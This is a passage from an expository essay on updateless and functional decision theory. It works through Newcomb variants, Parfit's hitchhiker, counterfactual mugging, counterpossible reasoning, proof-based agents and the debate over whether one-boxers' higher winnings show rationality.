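In 2010 Dai found a flaw in this first version. Suppose someone copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to pick A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their picks differ. Copy 1 compares "A on input 1" with "B on input 1", and neither looks better unless she already knows what she would do on input 2. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, has the agent compare whole policies:

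EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm follows f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, before looking at her input, X, and then returns f*(X). The policy "A on 1, B on 2" earns both copies $10. The reverse policy is just as good, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. The policy version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, also matters in some problems with several agents.

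An updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and she scores higher the more probability she gives to the colour that comes up. Her best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, so after one red draw she says 4/9, as a Bayesian would. Her answers depend on what she sees, but she chose the rule for answering by how well it would do across all possible orders of drawing.

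In the three cases that follow, the formula reduces to multiplying the payoff in each possible situation by the probability of that situation under a given policy, then adding up the results. The agent does this for each policy.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

Yudkowsky and Soares take this variant from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are now transparent, so the agent can see the $1,000,000 in the large box before she chooses. The predictor put it there only if it forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

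She might see the large box full or empty, and in either case she can leave the $1,000 or take it, which makes four policies. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
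| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. The updateless agent follows the first policy, so when she sees the million, she takes it and leaves the $1,000.

An agent who follows EDT takes both boxes. She can already see what the large box contains, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. If she sees that it is full, the probability of a full box is 1 whichever choice she considers, so she gets $1,000,000 if she leaves the $1,000 and $1,001,000 if she takes both. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty.

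Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor took the blindfold into account, she would face the ordinary problem and could expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. They find it alarming that accurate information could harm a rational agent so much. An updateless agent doesn't need a blindfold, because she can adopt a policy of responding the same way whatever she sees.

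Many philosophers think that leaving the $1,000 is plainly wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more. The updateless agent agrees that the box is full, but she also gives weight to the far more probable situation in which an agent with a different policy would see an empty one. Those who share Schwarz's view can reply that she knows she is not in that situation, so it should no longer matter to her. William MacAskill's Bomb case strengthens this objection because following the policy there is fatal.

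### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which more people agree with the updateless agent. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

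Once she reaches the city, an agent who follows EDT or CDT will not pay, because she is already safe and paying would only lose her $1,000. If she can foresee this while still in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

An updateless agent compares the two policies as they looked before the driver decided:

- Pay on reaching the city: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
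- Refuse on reaching the city: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

She pays, even though she is now safe and the driver can do nothing to her.

This is the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. If we add $1,001,000 to every outcome, the payoffs match. Paying after a rescue is worth $1,000,000, the same as leaving the $1,000 beside a full box. Refusing after a rescue is worth $1,001,000, the same as taking both full boxes. Death is worth $1,000, the same as taking the $1,000 beside an empty box. The two policies also differ by $979,010 in both problems.

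Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it inconsistent to pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because the prospect of death is vivid, or because refusing to pay would feel like betraying a rescuer. But if people favour paying because they value keeping promises, their intuition does not support a theory on which the agent should pay even if she cares only about her own money and survival.

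### Counterfactual mugging

In both of those cases, the agent who follows the best policy usually ends up rich or alive. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which following the best policy leaves her poorer. An honest predictor tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had no warning of the game and will never meet the predictor again.

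Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100. She knows that she will get nothing for it.

The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose that it forecasts payment with probability g if her policy is to pay, and with probability h if her policy is to refuse. Paying is the better policy when

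0.5 × (g − h) × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100,

which means that g must exceed h by more than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time about both kinds of agent would be good enough.

EDT recommends refusing for the same reason as before. The agent knows the coin landed tails, so paying would lose her $100, and it isn't evidence of any gain that would make up for the loss. Paying may be evidence that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she has already ruled heads out.

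Nesov says that paying looks like a good idea before the toss and a bad one afterwards, and he leaves readers to decide whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning. One commenter defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had withheld the $10,000 because the agent would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were someone who pays. Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed tails, so the two situations are no longer equally probable. They disagree only about whether the agent, once she knows the result, should still act on what she wanted before the toss.

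### Dependence and updating

UDT combines two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is about what the agent treats as depending on her choice, and the other is about whether she evaluates her options based on what she has observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise treat logical counterfactuals and policy selection as separate insights.

Each kind of dependence can go with or without updating. The table shows the resulting advice, for an agent who chooses after the predictor has acted:

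| What counts as depending on the choice | Updates on observations? | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Hitchhiker, in the city | Counterfactual mugging, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects only | Yes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Causal effects only | No | Two boxes | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Whatever the choice is evidence for | Yes | One box | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
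| Whatever the choice is evidence for | No | One box | One box | Pay | Pay |
| Whatever depends on the agent's algorithm | Yes | One box | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Whatever depends on the agent's algorithm | No | One box | One box | Pay | Pay |

One-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem requires only the first idea. The agent sees no evidence about what is in the opaque box, so she has nothing to update on, and her policy is a single act. She one-boxes if she treats the prediction as varying with her choice and two-boxes if she treats it as fixed. A causal decision theorist who gives up updating still two-boxes at this point, because her choice does not cause the prediction.

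The other three cases need both ideas. An evidential decision theorist refuses in them because she updates, not because she relies on evidence. Suppose she instead evaluated each policy using her probabilities from before she saw anything. Adopting the policy of leaving the $1,000 would then be strong evidence that the large box will be full, so she would leave the money. She would also stop paying in XOR blackmail, since her policy is no evidence about termites until a letter arrives.

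FDT already contains both ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas for EDT and CDT condition the expected value on the observation x. In their formula for FDT, x only identifies which output of the procedure the agent is choosing, such as its output on seeing a full box. FDT therefore agrees with UDT in all four columns, even when the agent evaluates one act at a time.

A person can therefore accept one-boxing and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. She would be objecting to ignoring what one has learned, and in the ordinary Newcomb problem she learns nothing relevant before choosing. Objections to the first idea apply more widely, because one-boxing depends on it in every version of Newcomb's problem.

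### Which earlier standpoint?

An updateless agent has to evaluate her policies from some set of prior beliefs, and the theory does not specify which. A commenter on Nesov's essay imagines a rival predictor who pays $10,000 to people who would refuse to hand over the $100. Let p be the probability that the agent would meet the rival rather than Nesov's predictor. Paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

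The agent has met Nesov's predictor and knows its rules, but she cannot set p at zero on those grounds, because she learned them by observation. Another commenter puts the problem as a dilemma. If she goes back to the beliefs she held before she knew which predictor existed, she is relying on an outdated view of the world. If she uses everything she now knows, she also knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is a pure loss. The figure of $4,950 is calculated as if she knew the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. Defenders can say that the rival is too improbable to matter, which may be true, but that does not explain why she should use one piece of knowledge and not the other.

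In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to news as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the agent must still decide in advance which of her acts should depend on which information. No rule settles this independently of her prior beliefs, and if those beliefs are poor, she may commit herself to a poor policy.

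### Facts learned by thinking

The difficulty is worse for logical and mathematical facts. Suppose that the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the parity of some distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Before the agent calculates the digit, she gives odd and even a probability of 50% each, and paying is again worth $4,950. After she has calculated it, she can pay only if she keeps giving weight to a world that she has proved impossible, not just one that didn't happen.

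Abram Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, observes that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. To avoid all updating, an agent would have to choose her policy before thinking much about anything, when her beliefs may be very bad. Logical induction, which Demski regarded as the best theory of uncertainty about mathematics, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs formed in a short time. A later version, UDT 2, lets the agent decide how long to think before she settles on a policy, but Demski thinks this does not really solve the problem.

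One proposal in the discussion of Soto's essay is to update on the results of computations but not on observations. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She would refuse to pay once she had calculated the digit of pi, and the proposal's supporter accepts that loss, partly because such cases seem rare. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between computation and observation, and adds that other agents might profit from not updating on either. Demski is also uncomfortable treating the two so differently, though he still thinks it worth being updateless about empirical facts. A comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* considers a compromise in which the agent stops paying on the day she would have learned the digit anyway.

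Updatelessness can also matter when the box is opaque. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate its forecast for herself. If she does this and treats the result as settled, she is in the same position as someone looking into a transparent box, and she takes both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this leaves the opaque box empty. Updatelessness is unnecessary in the ordinary problem only if the agent cannot work out the forecast before she chooses.

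### Several updateless agents

Demski also worries about games between updateless agents. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless driver can adopt the policy of never swerving. If her opponent learns of this policy and responds in the usual way, he swerves. But if both drivers are updateless, each tries to settle her policy before taking account of the other's, and they may crash. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." The drivers could avoid it if they started from the same prior beliefs, but two separate agents have no guarantee of that. Newcomb's predictor creates no such race, because it has nothing to win and only responds to the policy it foresees.

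## Does it make sense to ask what would follow if a fixed calculation came out differently?

An agent using FDT has to reason from logically impossible suppositions. If her decision procedure returns one-boxing, then a conditional that begins "if it had returned two-boxing" is a counterpossible, like one that begins "if 6288 + 1048 had equalled 7337". Critics doubt that there is a definite answer to what would follow from such a supposition. If there isn't, FDT cannot recommend anything, because it calculates every expected value under one of these suppositions.

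EDT avoids the difficulty because it evaluates an act only by what the act is evidence for. Wei Dai's updateless theory still faces it, because the agent has to rely on a "mathematical intuition", which Dai left unexplained, to work out how the world would go if her algorithm returned a different output from the one it actually returns.

### A gap its authors admit

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They want an operator that takes any logical sentence and gives the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. Instead, they give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on her procedure's output. This makes the formula usable, but it assumes an answer to the hard question of which arrows belong in the graph. Judea Pearl has explained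 how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for logical arrows, and they called finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

They considered getting round the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. Using a different function is at least possible. But suppose her actual function is d, and she imagines using another function, f, that one-boxes. The predictor modelled d, so the prediction stays the same. To change it, she has to imagine that everyone who models d predicts as though d behaved like f, which brings back the impossible supposition.

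In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. Such agents could exist, so she would not have to imagine false mathematics. The suggestion may work for Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who examined an agent of that kind would have found a one-boxer, though a causal decision theorist would still object to letting the past examination vary. It works less well for twins. If a stranger in another galaxy happened to reason exactly as the agent does, the stranger would be no different if the agent were a different kind of person. FDT's advice to cooperate with such a stranger depends on the function they share.

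### What would follow from a false sum?

Mathematicians often suppose something impossible to refute it, as when they derive a contradiction from the supposition that there is a largest prime number. Schwarz points out that in these arguments they accept whatever follows from the supposition, including the contradiction. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent supposed that her procedure returned two-boxing and reasoned this way, she could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain $1,000,000, and that it would contain a round square.

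She therefore has to stop some of the consequences from following, which makes her probabilities incoherent. Presumably she remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes the supposition, since otherwise she could not calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic implies that her procedure does not return two-boxing. She would then be certain of the arithmetic and also certain that something it implies is false, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. Schwarz adds that this undermines the claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which provides a foundation for CDT, also applies to FDT. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

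The supposition "if FDT returned two-boxing on this input" is also unusually general, because it concerns every place and time at which anything computes the function. Philosophers have reasonably good accounts of conditionals such as "if the match had been dry", which concerns one match at one time. Suppose FDT returns one act in Newcomb's problem and another in some unrelated problem. Schwarz asks whether the agent may hold the second output fixed while she varies the first. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

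William MacAskill raises a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 has radically different laws of nature, because those laws rely on mathematics. It might have no atoms, electrons or anything of value. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine a world just like ours except for the prediction and the box. MacAskill thinks that, until they explain how to pick out that world, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

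Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The agent also needs to know only how the prediction would change if her procedure had a different output, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible worlds. People are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and thinking through what that implies.

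The comparison with unsettled mathematics fits an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do, but FDT also requires her to make the supposition when she is almost certain that her procedure returns one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a closer parallel for that case. They suggest that if Fermat's last theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. Mathematicians proved that a counterexample to the theorem would give rise to a very peculiar elliptic curve, which was a step towards proving the theorem. So reasoning from an impossibility can be informative, but it depends on following one line of derivation from the false premise and ignoring the others. A definition of counterpossibles would have to specify which lines count, and the reply does not supply one, though it shows that people can reason this way without it.

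### Does causal decision theory need impossible suppositions too?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theorists are no better off. Suppose a causal decision theorist has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and found $1,000. She would say that if she had taken only one box, she would have left with nothing, but in that scenario a perfect predictor has made a mistake.

They support this argument with a case adapted from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted where she will be, and he will be there too. She can stay, or she can spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. She values survival at $1,000,000. An agent who follows FDT accepts that she will die either way, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

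A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed while she varies her own. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she expects Death there too, so Aleppo looks safer, but once she expects to flee, Damascus looks safer. On Joyce's version of CDT, she settles where the options look equally good, with a 50.05% probability of staying. She then evaluates each option as though it gave her a roughly even chance of survival. She would turn down a truly random coin offered for $1, even though it would actually give her a 50% chance of escaping.

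Schwarz answers that most causal decision theorists do not think CDT gets such cases wrong. He also denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. When a two-boxer considers what would happen if she took one box, she imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing and that the box contains whatever it already contains. She does not imagine one-boxing while her decision function outputs two-boxing. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares consider only Pearl's comparatively sketchy version of CDT. Even that version probably does not need impossible suppositions, and the versions of David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do not.

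Schwarz's answer works well when the predictor is fallible, because the imagined scenario is then one of the predictor's occasional errors. With a perfect predictor, the causal decision theorist imagines something that the problem rules out by stipulation. But that scenario is still possible in a way that a different result for a sum is not, because the predictor could have been less than perfect.

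Yudkowsky and Soares give another version of the argument, which does not need a perfect predictor. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, so a causal decision theorist who compares several acts is also comparing things that cannot all happen. They conclude that anyone who denies that an agent can "control" her function's output should also deny that she can control her act. The parallel is fair with respect to control, but it does not help define FDT's suppositions, because a deterministic world could have started differently, and the agent would then have acted differently without any change to mathematics.

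### Predictors that are not exact copies

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the objection further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A realistic predictor will run a different algorithm from the agent's, one whose results reliably match her choices. Suppose her algorithm in fact returns one-boxing. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's algorithm would also return two-boxing in the impossible world where hers does, and that FDT therefore gives no advice in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

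Yudkowsky and Soares treat an imperfect model like a calculator that sometimes errs, so its prediction still depends on the agent's function, but more weakly. This comparison fits a predictor that computes the agent's function with occasional errors. It also fits one that reaches the same outputs by a shorter method, since two procedures can compute the same function. The predictor therefore doesn't have to simulate the agent exactly. But many predictors would compute a different function that happens to agree with the agent's 99% of the time. The comparison doesn't show how that function's output would change if the agent's did, because both calculators in the comparison perform addition.

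An obvious repair is to use probabilities. The agent could ask how much money she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm returns one-boxing, and how much if she learned that it returns two-boxing. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Against the predictor that only reads a gene, learning that her algorithm one-boxes is evidence that she has the favorable gene, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing where FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing. It would also have her give up smoking in the lesion case.

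She might count only what she learns about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog then changes the case so that the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks for it, damages the health of anyone who has it and makes them more likely to smoke. Abstaining is now evidence that the algorithm has not harmed her, so the repaired theory again tells her to abstain. FDT therefore needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are connected that is not just how often their outputs agree. The measure must also ignore irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same jokes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any such measure exists.

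Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version close to the repair, in which the agent conditions on her procedure's output instead of intervening on it. Some functional decision theorists hope to develop it. They would need conditional probabilities that still make sense when the condition is a false logical sentence, and in 2017 nobody had formally defined these. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT written in reply to Bentham's Bulldog, leaves this part of the dispute to others because its author says they don't know enough about research on logical counterfactuals.

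### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

Even if we knew what would follow from a different output, we would still need to know which physical systems compute the function. MacAskill argues that this question has no objective answer. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and leaves it out whenever ours shows one. When someone enters 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336.

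If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and returns its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both machines add and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's physical states. Under one interpretation the agent should one-box, and under another she should two-box.

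Theories of physical computation usually identify the algorithm a process runs by mapping its physical states to the states of a program. MacAskill points out that this tends to find too many algorithms, because one process can have many such mappings. Part of the US economy, for example, might happen to match the agent's decision procedure. If so, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction, and the agent would have to take the economic difference into account when choosing between boxes.

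Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle about a duplicate who is psychologically identical to the agent until they play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the duplicate defects. If the agent also defects, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they seem to be running different algorithms, so she should have defected. Whether the algorithms match therefore appears to depend on the choice that the match is supposed to guide. Identifying an algorithm by its responses to all inputs, not just its latest output, might settle whether they match before the choice, but it would then be necessary to explain why two identical players diverged.

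A defender can answer the calculator example more directly by pointing out that anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays, however people read the minus sign. Likewise, an agent who supposes that she one-boxes can infer what a simulation of her does, even if the simulation records one-boxing with a different symbol. Some limit on translations is still needed, because with enough freedom to relabel, almost anything can stand for anything else.

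### Does the advice jump?

MacAskill describes a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, that makes people more likely to one-box and also directly causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. In a second version, another person looks for the condition, infers from it that the agent will one-box, and fills the box. MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend one-boxing here, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that the presence of a predictor should matter so much.

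He then imagines intermediate cases, in which the person only partly understands what she is doing, or the physical condition gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice.

Part of this objection does not apply to FDT as its proponents use it. In Levinstein and Soares's eye-colour case, a person makes the forecast and FDT still recommends two-boxing, because the agent's procedure does not affect her eye colour. Adding a person who reads the lesion should make no difference either. MacAskill considers this position, which Abram Demski suggested to him, and replies that it makes FDT much less appealing. In his examples, a predictor might rely on Scots tending to one-box and the English to two-box, or might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour so that she struggles to leave it. He thinks few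 people who favour one-boxing do so only because the predictor might be simulating them.

The intermediate cases are harder to dismiss. A switch in advice is not itself a fault. EDT switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, because the expected values of the two acts move smoothly towards each other and cross. A switch in FDT's advice would be just as easy to explain if subjunctive dependence came in degrees. But if two systems either compute the same function or do not, the difference that the output makes to the probability of a full box could jump from 0 to 0.98 at a single step. Averaging over graphs, as Levinstein and Soares allow, makes the advice change smoothly with the agent's confidence, but the jump remains in the facts she is unsure about.

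### Pragmatic FDT

A variant known as pragmatic FDT gives up on defining sameness of algorithms and asks the agent to look for matches she can find and use. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected value. This is her default.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each match, she finds the policy with the highest expected value, assuming that the matching process will follow suit. She weights this by the probability that the match is real. If it is not real, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT supposes.
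4. She adopts the best policy if it beats the default, and otherwise keeps the default.

The test for a match allows relabelling. Let f be the agent's process and g the other one. They match if there are two reversible translations, S for inputs and T for outputs, such that

T(f(x)) = g(S(x))

for every relevant input x. In other words, running the first process and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the question and running the second. MacAskill's calculators pass. S leaves each sum as it is, and T reverses the sign, so 7336 becomes −7336. It no longer matters what the minus sign means abroad. The translations can also ignore detail, treating every way of typing "2 + 2" as one input, and they may cover only part of what the processes do. Two negotiators might match in how they respond to a low offer and in nothing else.

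On its own, this test excludes very little. In Newcomb's problem the agent receives one input and gives one output, and some translation will match that output to almost anything, including her genes. She therefore needs evidence that the match is reliable, and pragmatic FDT relies on ordinary methods for getting it. She can check whether two computers run the same code, or whether two different sorting programs always return the same list. If she cannot look inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. She can test a supposed predictor in randomised trials to find out whether it tracks decisions or only a trait that usually goes with them. A gene fails because it does not change when people decide differently. The US economy is excluded because nobody has found a match there that an agent could use.

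In Newcomb's problem, let m be the probability that the match is real and p the probability that CDT gives to a full box. If a real match means a correct prediction, one-boxing beats the default when

m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × p × $1,000,000 > p × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which simplifies to m × (1 − p) > 0.001. With p at 0.5, m needs to exceed only 0.002.

Pragmatic FDT allows its advice to switch as predictors improve, perhaps twice. If the predictor goes by nationality, the agent two-boxes, since her decision does not affect where she comes from. If it simulates her, she one-boxes. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, her best policy is to one-box there and two-box in reality. In each case the advice changes because a usable match has appeared or altered, which is a better reason than that the predictor has become sufficiently like a person. The proposal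 also usually favours two-boxing against a shrewd human with a good instinct for character, a predictor that falls between the nationality reader and the simulator. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's third step, because a very small chance that the human's instinct tracks the agent's decision should be enough for one-boxing, unless she is already nearly sure that the box is full.

The inequality can also lead the agent into a cycle. Suppose she foresees that she will one-box and that an excellent predictor will have foreseen it too. She may then set p above 0.999, where no value of m can satisfy the inequality, so she returns to her default of taking both boxes. Once she foresees that, she lowers p, and one-boxing looks better again. The procedure needs a rule for setting p that prevents this cycle.

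Pragmatic FDT is a working method that offers a precise condition for a match but leaves the agent to judge which matches to trust, and two agents with different abilities may rightly reach different decisions. She must still evaluate policies that she will not follow. She avoids absurd conclusions by keeping to a fixed way of reasoning and not deriving everything she could from the supposition that she follows one. A predictor that rewarded her for choosing the second-best option by her own method would defeat this method.

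### Replacing the supposition with a proof

For agents that are computer programs, proof search offers a way to define what would follow if a fixed calculation came out differently. Let A be the agent's program and U a program for the whole situation, including the predictor and the payoff. A can read the code of both. A searches for proofs of statements such as "if A returns one-boxing, then U returns $1,000,000", and performs the act for which it can prove the highest payoff.

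Suppose the predictor's program provably gives the same output as A. If A returns one-boxing, so does the predictor's program, the opaque box is full, and U returns $1,000,000. Similarly, if A returns two-boxing, U returns $1,000. A therefore one-boxes, without ever having to describe a world with different arithmetic. The predictor can use different code as long as A can prove that the outputs agree, so whether two processes run the same algorithm becomes a question about what is provable.

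The trouble is that in these proofs, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If A one-boxes, every statement beginning "if A returns two-boxing" is therefore true, including "if A returns two-boxing, it gets a billion dollars". The method works only if A does not find a proof of such a statement while it is deciding.

The five-and-ten problem shows how it can. A must take either $5 or $10, and U pays whatever it takes. A looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if A takes the $5, it gets x, and if A takes the $10, it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement

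S: if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0.

If S has a proof, a long enough search will find it, and A will take the $5. The first half of S is then true because A gets $5, and the second half is also true because A does not take the $10. So if S has a proof, S is true, and A's proof system can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any such system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. A therefore finds a proof of S, which contains no mistakes, and takes the $5.

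One remedy is to add a rule that if A proves it will not perform some act, it performs that act immediately. A reliable system of proof then cannot contain a proof that A will avoid the $10, because A would respond by taking the $10 and the conclusion would be false. The rule also blocks the argument above, because the system can no longer show that finding S would lead A to take the $5. However, the rule does not guarantee that the remaining provable conditionals describe what we would ordinarily call an act's consequences. It also does not help a human facing Newcomb's predictor, because she cannot read her own code or the predictor's and could at best hope to prove that the prediction usually matches her choice.

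## Do one-boxers' higher winnings show that one-boxing is rational?

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Many one-boxers think this settles the dispute, since the chooser cares only about money. They taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" An advantage of this argument is that counting winnings doesn't require a theory of counterpossibles. But the winnings support one-boxing only if the right people are being compared, and the two sides disagree about who those people are.

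### The argument

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers win more on average but deny that this shows one-boxing is rational.

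One way to justify that step is to define the rational option as the one with the highest average return among those who choose it. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this average is EDT's expected value, so the definition assumes that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers' rationality is supposed to best explain why they are richer.

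### Were the riches ever on offer?

Causal decision theorists explain the winnings differently. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, James Joyce's similar reply is that we shouldn't think less of an agent for being in a situation that punishes rational dispositions.

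Wells supports this reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer but wastes $1,000 each time, while Green could not have done better. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers are rich for the same reason as Blue, which is that they have had better opportunities, even though they have not used them well.

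The parallel shows that higher average winnings are not always a sign of better choices. It is less clear that it explains away one-boxers' higher winnings in Newcomb's problem. A person's eyes don't turn blue when she becomes convinced that one-boxing is rational, but her brain may well look different if she is convinced before the scan.

Lewis doubted that his reply should move a one-boxer, and he regretfully called the dispute "a standoff". He imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing makes the million almost certain, so EDT calls it rational, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two equally, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is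 worth $1,000 more and they are not equal. Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and an evidential decision theorist can consistently deny that anyone could enrich people for choices that are irrational by her standards without taking them by surprise.

### What does the predictor reward?

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, however they reach that decision. They contrast it with a predictor that enriches only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Their winnings would not be an argument for the theory, because that predictor would be rewarding a way of deciding rather than a choice that anyone can make.

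Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees about what the predictor rewards but reads Lewis more charitably, as perhaps meaning only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. Greene thinks causal decision theorists should then accept that rational people end up poorer in this problem, without blaming the predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, but admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose, for example, that someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The rule is stated only in terms of acts, but that agent is always punished, while a causal decision theorist might not be.

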